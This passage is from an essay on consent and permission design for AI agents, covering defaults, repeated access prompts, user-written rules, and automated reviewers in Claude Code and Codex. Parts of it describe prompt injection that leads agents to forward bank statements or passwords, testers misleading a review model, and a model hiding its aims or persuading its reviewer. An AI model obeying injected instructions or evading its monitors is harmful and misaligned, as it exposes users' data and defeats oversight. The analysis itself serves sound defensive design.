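Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Reviewing a plan lets the user catch some of these mistakes before the agent starts, but the plan can't cover what the agent learns later. In the landlord task, the plan would be to find his message, read it and create an event. The user would approve this before the agent had read the message and any malicious instructions in it.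 Her approval would stop the agent from forwarding her bank statements only if the host compared each later action with the plan and blocked any that weren't part of it.

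## How long a default-off setting stays off

A user who approves nearly every prompt is still partly protected if she leaves some data sources unconnected, because the agent can't read them. This protection lasts only while those sources stay unconnected. People keep default settings very often, but much of the evidence for this comes from situations where nobody asks them again. An agent can ask whenever another source would help with a task.

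### Why people keep a default

Psychologists give three main reasons why people keep default settings. Changing a setting takes effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever chose it. Finally, they treat the default as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss, and people tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

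At first, effort and loss aversion help keep a mailbox disconnected. Once the user connects it, they help keep it connected, because access is now the status quo and she would lose a useful feature by disconnecting.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2003 study of organ donation, in which Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. Others read that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% stayed donors. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed to donate, which suggests that the 42% figure was low because people could avoid the question.

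Real registers showed an even larger difference. In European countries where people had to sign up, between 4% and 28% were registered donors, compared with between 86% and almost 100% where the law presumed consent unless people objected. The Netherlands, with 15.8 million people, mailed more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, but the share of donors did not change. However, a letter with a form is a weaker prompt than a button that appears when someone wants what it offers.

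Presumed consent had a much smaller effect on actual donations, because families and doctors also influence what happens. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that it raised donations by about 16%. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, also treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. The results varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default reduced uptake.

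To find out why, two coders rated how strongly each study's design involved each of the three reasons. Defaults worked better when people could take them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. Effort made no detectable difference, but Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that few of the studies varied it. They mention that Chile replaced a tick-box for leaving the donor register with a notarised statement, a kind of change that their data don't include.

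Default-off settings in assistants are weak as recommendations, because a company that leaves mailbox access off may also advertise it to the user. How quickly users decide may also matter. White and colleagues (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that a default favouring the desired action had more influence when people decided quickly, and little or no advantage when they took longer. A user who has thought about whether she wants an assistant in her mailbox will probably act on her decision, whatever the initial setting.

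### Unticked boxes and plain questions

Cookie notices, which ask website visitors to accept tracking, let researchers test defaults on people who aren't thinking about an experiment. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) showed different notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One experiment compared the same lists of boxes with the boxes initially ticked or unticked. When they started ticked, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything. When they started unticked, fewer than 0.1% did, and between 1% and 4% allowed at least one item.

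To check whether the German site was typical, Utz and colleagues obtained about three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies such notices. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 5.59% accepted when the boxes started unticked and 98.84% when they started ticked. The rates differ from those on the German site, but the default has a large effect in both datasets.

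Other visitors saw no boxes, only "Accept" and "Decline" buttons of equal prominence, and more of them accepted than declined. Visitors rarely ticked a box on their own but were quite willing to agree when asked directly, much like the people in the organ-donation experiment who had to choose. A connector that stays off on a settings page resembles the unticked box. When the agent requests that connector during a task, the user's choice is closer to the one between the two buttons.

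The design of the question also affects how many people accept. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their ordinary browsing. Removing the "Reject all" button from the first page, so that refusing took an extra step, raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 to 20 points.

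Participants rarely used the detailed choices, consenting to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. They were mostly young and university-educated, and many came through a computer science mailing list, so other people might well have used these choices even less. Finer permissions for an agent could still help by making people hesitate before they accept everything, but these results give little reason to expect users to fit the permissions to the task.

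Users may turn on connectors far more often than they accept tracking cookies. Connecting a mailbox, for example, lets the assistant do what the user has just asked for, while tracking gives a website visitor almost nothing she wants.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Apple's App Tracking Transparency combines a default-off setting with a prompt. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, describe this as a move from opt-out to opt-in.

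Estimates of how many people agree vary widely. Soon after the launch, the analytics company Flurry put the rate at 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide, according to *Apple gets 4% US opt-in rate under ATT*, a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Martechvibe's *The ATT Effect* reports that four years after the launch, another measurement company, AppsFlyer, put it at almost 50%. These companies count different groups of users and sell their services to advertisers, so one company's figures over time are more informative than a comparison between companies.

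Adjust, a third such company, reported an ATT opt-in rate of 16% in May 2021 and 25% the next year, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* (2022). Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) puts the rate among users who saw the prompt at 34% in the second quarter of 2023 and 35% two years later. By early 2026 the rate had reached 38%, according to Adjust (2026).

The acceptance rate more than doubled in those five years, although the default did not change. Adjust attributes the increase to better-designed prompts, explanations that apps show beforehand, and users' growing familiarity with such requests. The 2026 figure excludes iPhone users who block all apps from asking to track them. If reluctant users increasingly did this, the rate among the others would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

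In 2025, the share of users who agreed also varied by type of app, with half agreeing in sports games but only 14% in education apps. Even 14% is over a hundred times the share of visitors who ticked every box on the German website. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a default-off setting is much less likely to stay off once software can ask the user to change it.

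### What wears a default down

*Cookiescanner* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting consent notices, uses Gray and colleagues' classification of manipulative interface techniques. The relevant ones include "nagging", where an interface keeps diverting people from what they came to do, and "forced action", where they must do one thing to get access to another. A request to connect a source isn't necessarily manipulative, since an agent needs the calendar to check whether Thursday is free. But honest requests can also wear users down until they turn the setting on.

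Google launched Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature on 14 January 2026. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* describes several pop-ups about the feature that its writer saw on different devices within weeks of the launch. The choices were "Get started" and "Not now", so he could only decline by postponing the decision. He kept refusing, then found that a related setting, which lets Gemini draw on past chats, was on by default and stayed on after he pressed "Not now".

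A user who accepts the invitation reaches the screen with the "Connect all" button. The screen also offers "Don't connect", so refusing there takes no more effort than accepting. Google does not say whether choosing "Don't connect" stops later invitations.

Connecting one data source can also require changes to other settings. To use Google Photos with Personal Intelligence, a user must turn on face grouping, identify her own face and let Google estimate missing locations. Connecting Gmail requires the "smart features" setting, and Personal Intelligence as a whole requires Gemini to keep a record of her activity. Someone who had turned all of these off for good reasons would have to reverse several decisions to get an answer about one photograph. Because the settings are separate, she would also have to remember to turn them off again if she later disconnected Photos.

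People often imagine that they will lose something by declining cookies. Of the 94 people who told Utz and colleagues what they thought declining would do, 28 expected to lose access to the website. A user who denies an agent access to her data does lose something. If she keeps her mailbox disconnected, the assistant can't find the landlord's message, and she has to find it herself or give up on the request.

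The vendor can also change the default or users' existing settings, which affects many people at once. Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and said in October that most other Claude apps would follow. Claude Code users who had chosen another default might see a one-time prompt asking whether to switch. Vendors can also make a setting more protective. When Google launched Personal Intelligence, it disconnected Workspace and Photos for people who had already connected them to Gemini, and those users had to reconnect them.

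### Erosion in Claude Code

Google's guide doesn't include a take-up rate for Personal Intelligence, so we can only guess what share of users accept such an invitation. The best available measurement of erosion is for a different default, Claude Code's prompts before it runs shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A developer can write an allow-rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt, or turn permission prompts off with bypass mode.

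Anthropic reported the following for June 2026:

| Change to the default | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python | Another 43% |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

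An interpreter rule permits almost anything. A rule for Python, for example, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends them to another computer. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as Anthropic's wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote an allow-rule wrote one this broad. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

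Some of these figures may overstate the erosion at any given moment. The 62% includes every developer who has ever used bypass mode, even one who used it once on a project she was about to throw away. The session figure avoids this problem, and it still shows that in a quarter of interactive sessions, the user had turned off the prompts before the agent proposed its first command. A few heavy users could account for many of those sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the share of users behind them.

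Anthropic had the same stake in these figures as in its tester study, but they come from ordinary use, so they are better evidence of habits than survey answers. They are weaker evidence about connectors, because someone using an assistant for email would probably see far fewer requests to connect a source than a developer sees command prompts, and might take each one more seriously. Her default-off settings would therefore probably stay off longer, though these data don't show how much longer.

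### The arithmetic of repeated requests

Suppose a source starts off, the agent can ask for it during a task, and a single acceptance leaves it on. Let *q* be the probability that the user accepts any one request. She has to refuse every time for the source to stay off, so after *n* requests

probability that the source is still off = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If she accepts one request in five, *q* is 0.2, and the probability that the setting is still off after ten requests is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. On average, she would accept on the fifth request.

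| Chance of accepting each request | Still off after 1 request | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Practically 0% |

These values of *q* are illustrative, not measurements for connectors. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is a poor substitute for such measurements, because connecting a mailbox is an unusual step with lasting effects. The default can fail even when the user is careful, because someone who refuses 95% of requests will probably have connected the source by the fourteenth request.

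The formula assumes that answers are independent and that *q* stays the same, and neither is quite true. One reason is that users differ. If one user in five accepts every request and the other four refuse every time, the average acceptance rate is 20%, but 80% of users still have the source off after ten requests. If instead half the users accept each request with probability 0.35 and half with probability 0.05, the average is again 20%, and about 31% of users still have the source off after ten requests. Whenever users differ in this way, applying the formula to the average *q* overstates how many of them turn the source on.

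The same user's *q* may also change over time. It may fall if she has firmly decided against a connection and repeated requests annoy her. It may rise if she tires of refusing, or if she badly needs the result when the request arrives. Such timing is particularly likely with agents, because they ask for a source when a task calls for it. A user might refuse nine requests to connect her calendar when she has no pressing need for it, then accept the tenth while trying to rearrange a day of meetings.

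A company sets *n* by deciding how often its assistant may ask, and it affects *q* through the design of the screen. If hiding the refusal button raised acceptance of a connector request by 22 percentage points, as it did for cookies, *q* would rise from 0.2 to 0.42. The chance that the source was still off after five requests would then fall from 33% to 7%.

Users can turn a source off again. Suppose that in each task, a user turns the source on with probability *q* if it is off, and turns it off with probability *r* if it is on. In the long run, the source is off in *r*/(*q* + *r*) of tasks. The probability *r* is likely to be much smaller than *q*, because requests to connect appear during tasks, while users usually have to think of disconnecting on their own. If *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.02, the source is off in about 9% of tasks.

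### Switches a prompt can't change

A source is more likely to stay off if the user can't turn it on just by accepting a prompt. An assistant could tell the user that her mailbox is off and leave her to find the setting on a separate page. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, participants opened a further page of options in only 6.9% of cases. If 7% of the people who would press "Connect" in a prompt would also visit a settings page, *q* would fall from 0.2 to 0.014, and the source would have an 87% chance of staying off through ten requests.

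This estimate is probably too optimistic. Cookie settings offered the participants little, and people will look harder for a setting that gives them something they want. The extra page also loses its effect if the prompt links straight to the switch. When it works, it adds as much effort for a user with a good reason to connect her mailbox as for one who would have clicked without thinking. The extra effort may be worthwhile for a mailbox but would be tiresome for a weather service.

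A gentler method is to let people ignore the request. Nouwens and colleagues compared pop-ups that blocked the page with banners that did not. People ignored the banners almost four times as often, but among those who answered, acceptance was about the same. An assistant could do as much of the task as possible without the user's calendar, then mention at the end that access would have helped. The user could then leave access off without having to refuse.

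Apple's setting that stops apps from asking goes further, because it reduces the number of requests, *n*, to zero. An equivalent for agents would let a user rule out access to her mailbox once and never be asked again. She could still reverse that decision in the settings, but no prompt would appear for her to accept in a moment of stress.

In a workplace, an administrator can take the decision away from the user. Anthropic lets Claude Code administrators set the mode in which everyone's sessions start, or disable the automated reviewer. Setting the starting mode is the weaker control because users can ordinarily switch modes with a keystroke, but they cannot switch to a disabled mode. Google excluded work and school accounts from Personal Intelligence at launch, so people with those accounts could not turn it on.

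Such a lock replaces the user's *q* with the administrator's. She is likely to decide without the pressure of any one employee's deadline, and she can ask why the agent needs the source. But she may get the same request from fifty employees, and if she agrees, the source can become available to all of them. Administrators also use this power to loosen controls. Garner Health, a customer Anthropic describes, used its managed settings to make the automated reviewer the default for all 550 employees.

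Locking a setting off can push people towards something less safe if it gets in the way of ordinary work. According to Anthropic, permission fatigue was driving engineers at the software company Gusto to bypass the checks entirely. An employee who can't connect her mailbox may paste messages into the chat or open the mailbox in a browser that the agent controls. For the lock to be effective, the administrator has to restrict those routes as well and offer a reasonably quick way to approve connections that people need.

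## Rules the user sets in advance

An administrator can block a data source for a whole workplace. A user can set her own, more selective limits by writing standing rules before the agent starts work. Each rule allows a kind of action, requires the agent to ask every time, or forbids it. When she allows or forbids an action in advance, she has time to think about the decision, whereas an ask rule leaves it to a prompt.

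### How software applies a rule

The host compares each action the agent proposes with all the rules, and several may match. Suppose the user has allowed changes to her calendar but has a never rule against sending anything to other people. If the agent proposes to create the meeting with the landlord as a guest, both rules match, because the action would change the calendar and send him an invitation.

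Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an engine in which the strictest matching rule wins. With allow, ask and never numbered 0, 1 and 2,

decision = the highest number among the matching rules, or 1 if no rule matches.

The invitation scores 2, so the engine blocks it. The order in which the user wrote her rules doesn't matter, so a never rule holds whatever she allows later. People add broad allow rules when they tire of prompts, as many Claude Code users have. If the most permissive rule won, one careless allow rule could cancel several prohibitions.

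A "never" rule also makes access easier to withdraw. In AC4A, the access-control system by Sharma and Grossman, two permissions can cover the same data, so removing one may leave the access in place. If the strictest matching rule always applied, the user could add a prohibition without having to find every overlapping permission.

Exceptions are awkward if a never rule always overrides an allow rule. A user who wants the agent to email nobody but her landlord can't combine a broad never rule with a narrow allow rule, so she has to write the exception into the prohibition itself. ConLeash, the system proposed in *Options, Not Clicks*, instead follows the most specific matching rule, so a narrow permission can override a broad refusal. It asks the user if the most specific rules conflict or no rule applies. She can also state prohibitions that no later approval overrides. This seems more practical,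 since most rules need exceptions and only a few have to be absolute.

### What a rule can be about

| Subject of the rule | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Allow `create_event` | Also covers events that invite strangers |
| An argument, meaning a detail of the call | Allow `send_email` if the recipient is the landlord | The user has to know the tool's fields, and another mail tool needs its own rule |
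| A source | Never read the bank account | Doesn't cover a statement saved in Downloads |
| A consequence | Ask before spending money | The software has to recognise which actions spend money |

Systems for developers, such as the rule language Progent, mostly define rules in terms of tools and their arguments. Rules about consequences suit other people better, because someone who has never heard of `create_event` still knows whether she wants an assistant to spend her money. But the software then has to map each tool to its consequences.

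Yan's engine does this with a language model that reads each tool's name, description and list of arguments. For a test, three people labelled 120 tools from MCP servers, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes ones. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model matched the people's main label 90% of the time and their full set of labels 69% of the time. Yan then simulated never rules. The engine failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. When it referred uncertain cases to the user, the first figure fell to 11% and the second rose to 7%.

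These error rates might be lower for a more ordinary set of tools. But Yan didn't test misleading descriptions, which a malicious developer could write. The engine also classifies each tool rather than each call, so it can't distinguish harmless from dangerous uses of a tool that does many things. Yan concludes that the engine isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

### A simulated day with an assistant

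For the user study, Yan assigned each action to a category by hand, so classification errors could not affect the results. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which it sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, and reading bank transactions and private messages.

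Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or denied every action. In the second, a model let eight actions run and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Only the participant could refuse an action. In the third, participants wrote one rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

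| | Approval of every action | Model review with escalation | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time on decisions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules group blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions. After adjusting for the action and the order of presentation, Yan estimates that the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than when every action required approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with model review is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

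Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The ask rules turned 199 overreaching actions into prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The allow rules let through only 15 overreaching actions.

The rules were therefore not the main weakness. If the group that wrote rules had answered its prompts the way the people asked about every action answered the same ones, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than they did. Selection may explain part of the difference in answers, since people who wrote a never rule didn't see the corresponding prompts, which left more willing people to answer them. But it can't explain all of it, because even if everyone who didn't see a prompt would have refused, the group that wrote rules would have approved 54% of overreach, compared with 40% for the people asked about every action. Perhaps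 participants felt that they had already done the careful part by writing rules, but Yan's data can't show whether this is right.

"Never" rules worked best for private information. None of the requested tasks needed it, so the ten people who chose "never" blocked 20 overreaching actions without blocking anything their tasks required. The 23 who chose "ask" saw 46 such requests and approved 32. In the other categories, the six "never" rules blocked 11 overreaching actions but also 11 that the user's tasks required. With rules this broad, choosing "ask" was reasonable.

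Narrower rules might make people more willing to commit, though the obvious ones don't always work. A $30 spending cap would have blocked the ride the user had asked for and allowed the insurance and lounge pass she hadn't requested, because the ride cost more than either. A rule against public posts would have stopped the announcement without affecting the messages she wanted sent.

The participants' own rules also spared them only about two prompts each. The rules group saw about seven fewer prompts per person than the group that approved everything, but five of those were for the harmless actions outside the four categories.

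Yan was the study's only author and had no institutional ethics review. The simulation lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages. People might be more careful with their own. Yan also extended recruitment for the rules group alone, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the original recruits, the rules group still blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that approved every action, though only 16 people wrote rules. The three designs differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show that writing rules made people approve more.

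Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Even among those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, which many travellers would consider good service. Without that action, this group approved 32% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% with model review and 61% with rules, so the order of the three designs stays the same.

### Why the testers caught so much less

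Yan's participants refused 59.6% of overreach when they reviewed every action, while the professional testers in the coding study Anthropic commissioned refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A browser game helps explain the difference. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports 409,000 decisions by players who approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock.

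| | Coding study | Yan's approval of every action | Browser game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people knew | That it was a coding study | That their job was to supervise an assistant | That some commands were threats |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain sentence | A command |
| How many prompts deserved refusal | One per session | 7 of 18 | About 34% |
| Share of those refused | 13.6% | 59.6% | About 66% |

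Plain language probably helped Yan's participants, who spent about eight seconds on each prompt and needed no technical knowledge to understand "Read your private messages." But the game's players read raw commands and still caught about two thirds of the threats, so technical wording can't fully explain the coding study's results. The wording matters most when it doesn't show what a command will do. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, but 64.7% approved `npm run analyze`, a familiar-looking command that ran a script sending data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the script's contents.

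Fatigue can explain only a small part of the gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts while the testers often saw dozens, but the testers did badly even early in their sessions.

Whether people expect a threat probably matters more. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should buy extras, post publicly or read private messages without being asked. Participants then saw these same actions, and more than a third of their prompts gave them a reason to refuse. The game's players knew they were looking for threats, and some were too cautious. In 45% of responses, players refused a harmless command that cleared old build files. The testers had no such warning and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

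Yan's results are compatible with the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, where most prompts are probably routine. The people who reviewed every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones, so they would have approved about 94% of prompts if almost none had been overreach. They probably would have been less alert in that setting, though. The coding study is likely to be the better guide for someone whose agent rarely does anything wrong, even if the prompts are in plain language.

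### Getting rules with less effort

Letting the user describe a permission in ordinary words can save effort. In AC4A, she can ask to give the agent access to her July calendar, and a language model turns her request into a formal permission for her to review. Other systems try to learn from her decisions.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts whether a user would share a piece of data. For the study, 205 people first trained an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about data it might use, such as a passport number for a flight booking. They could share or withhold each item, and either make the answer permanent or ask to be consulted next time. The model combines a user's own answers with those of similar users. It was right 66.9% of the time with no history for a user, and 85.1% of the time in its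 final form. When it left less certain cases undecided, it was right in 94.4% of the rest.

These errors differ in cost. The model had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. Assuming that these figures treat "share" as the positive answer, which fits the proportions in the data, 1,000 requests would divide roughly as follows:

| | User would share | User would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Model shares | 593 | 46 |
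| Model withholds | 103 | 258 |

The 103 wrong refusals would cause extra prompts or failed tasks. The 46 wrong disclosures are worse because nobody can take the data back. They also make up about 15% of the items users wanted to withhold, which is a high rate for a system meant to protect that data.

Correct predictions can also be harmful, because the model learns what people do rather than what they should do. Nearly all the participants shared some data that the task didn't need, and when they believed an unnecessary item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A perfect predictor would reproduce those mistakes without giving the user another chance to notice them.

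ConLeash doesn't predict decisions. It lets the user choose how far each approval extends. Suppose the agent wants to read the tenancy agreement. ConLeash can offer to allow that file alone or everything in its folder. It records the choice as a boundary with four parts: where the data comes from (*i*), where it goes (*o*), how sensitive it is (*s*) and what the action does, such as reading or deleting (*E*). A later call runs without a prompt only if

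*i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *s* ⊑ *s*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′,

where the marked letters describe the approved boundary, ⊑ means "no broader than" and ⊆ means "contained in". If the user allowed reading in the tenancy folder, the agent could open another letter there. It would have to ask before reading her tax return in a different folder, emailing the agreement or deleting it.

The ConLeash study replayed 50 real sessions by six programmers, containing 1,435 tool calls. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary the user had previously approved. An ordinary "Always Allow" for the same tools caught none, since it ignores the details of each call. The comparison favours ConLeash because the study used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to identify crossings.

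A user study of ConLeash involved 16 people, 13 of whom admitted to using "Always Allow" to dismiss prompts. With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary interface. An earlier approval covered 41.9% of calls, so these ran without a prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash. Participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and the software correctly enforced 45. It couldn't interpret "don't touch my photos".

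ConLeash's lasting permissions are narrower, and therefore safer, than "Always Allow". But when an agent reaches a boundary, ConLeash prompts the user again, and they may approve as readily as Yan's participants did.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing such designs and uses it to test six permission assistants. In these tests, user input improved privacy and security, but permission fatigue affected the results, and no design was best in every context. Simulated users answered the prompts, so the results depend on how well they match real users' behaviour. According to Yan, one of the assistants turned a single decision into a broader rule, and the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

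### What an approval reveals

Wu and colleagues' model, ConLeash and this Janus assistant all use past decisions to make future ones. This works only if those decisions reflect lasting preferences.

There is some evidence that people make consistent choices about sharing data, at least over a short period. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of participants either shared everything or withheld everything when the data concerned entertainment or smart-home devices. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did so. Preferences were therefore easiest to predict for the kinds of data where mistakes matter least. Participants gave all their answers in one session of about 18 minutes, so the study didn't test whether they would answer the same way a month later.

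Yan found that participants' choices about what to allow changed within minutes. Before the simulated day, participants in the rules group answered two questions about each category, and their two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases. In another 22 cases, both answers were "allow" or both were "never", but participants set the matching rule in only half of these. Participants were also asked to approve 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had just said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

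Some users may have sensibly changed their minds when they saw the details, while others may have stopped paying attention. A record of the click alone doesn't show which happened. Repeated clicks add little evidence, because someone who approves 97% of prompts at random will approve three in a row about 91% of the time, whatever she wants.

A refusal is more informative than an approval because it is rarer, and software could reasonably respond to one by asking again before doing anything similar. After several approvals, it could suggest a narrow allow rule for the user to confirm, such as one covering mail to the landlord but nobody else. Yan proposes this for repeated messages to the same recipient. An expiry date would make the rule even safer, but ConLeash's rules can't yet express even "allow for today". The user would also have to confirm the rule through another prompt, and carelessly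 approving it would do more harm than carelessly approving a single action, because the rule would apply to every later message it covers.

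## When a model answers the prompt instead of the user

ConLeash and similar systems still prompt the user when an action falls outside her rules. An automated reviewer, which is a second model, can make these decisions instead. It allows or blocks the agent's proposed action, and the user usually sees no prompt. Claude Code's auto mode and the auto-review feature of OpenAI's Codex both work this way.

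### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the fixed order in which Claude Code checks each action. The user's standing rules come first. However, auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as the Python rules many developers have written, and sends the commands they cover to the reviewer.

If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, apart from some protected files. It prompts the user the first time the agent tries to read something outside that folder. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the reviewer.

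The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own commentary. Anthropic removed the commentary so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Leaving out the results protects against prompt injection. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send the user's passwords to a stranger, the reviewer sees the attempt and no request for it from the user, but never sees the page. A separate check scans the results for suspicious instructions and warns the agent about them.

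Because the reviewer doesn't see tool results or the agent's commentary, it can't tell whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" looked up that name or invented it. But when Anthropic included the results and commentary, the reviewer became worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic gave it only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

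In the version Anthropic first described, the reviewer first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, biased towards blocking. This step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The reviewer therefore reasons at more length about any action it flags, which cut that rate to 0.4%. This second step also let through some dangerous actions, raising the share of overreach that the reviewer missed from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for fewer interruptions.

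By default, the reviewer blocks dozens of kinds of action, including sending sensitive data to outside services, running downloaded code, changing live systems and destroying files that existed before the session. The list of blocked actions changes over time. Anthropic's first report gave pushing code directly to a project's main branch as an example of an action to block, but the current documentation allows it.

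The reviewer also takes into account what the user writes in the conversation. If she says "don't push", it blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction. She can also allow many actions it would otherwise block, but she has to be specific. "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch. The reviewer rereads the transcript each time to find her restrictions, so Anthropic warns that one can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A never rule still applies after the conversation is shortened.

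When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Wrongful blocks alone should rarely reach the limit of twenty, since at a rate of 0.4% that would take about 5,000 tool calls. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the task.

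### How Codex's auto-review differs

Codex relies first on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what the agent's commands can reach. Inside the sandbox, Codex can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands without review. A separate Codex agent reviews only the actions that have to leave the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

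They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than the 97% for people using Claude Code, but on its own it is an equally poor measure of safety.

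According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's policy, which companies and individual users can change.

The sandbox limits the damage from actions that nobody reviews. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which works independently of auto mode but can be combined with it. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers found ways to mislead the Codex reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

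### From optional preview to default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview for its Team plan, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the next week.

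By late November, the documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in manual mode. Unattended runs with no chosen mode also start in manual mode, and in those runs Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval. Users who had already chosen another default keep it.

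Claude Code keeps offering auto mode to developers who prefer manual review. When it asks a developer to approve a shell command, the options include "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and one of the options for approving a plan also starts auto mode. These repeated offers can wear down her preference for manual review, much as repeated requests for access can lead a user to turn on a data source that is off by default.

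Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises organisations to first decide which mode each group of employees starts in and who may change it.

### Why the error rates differ so much

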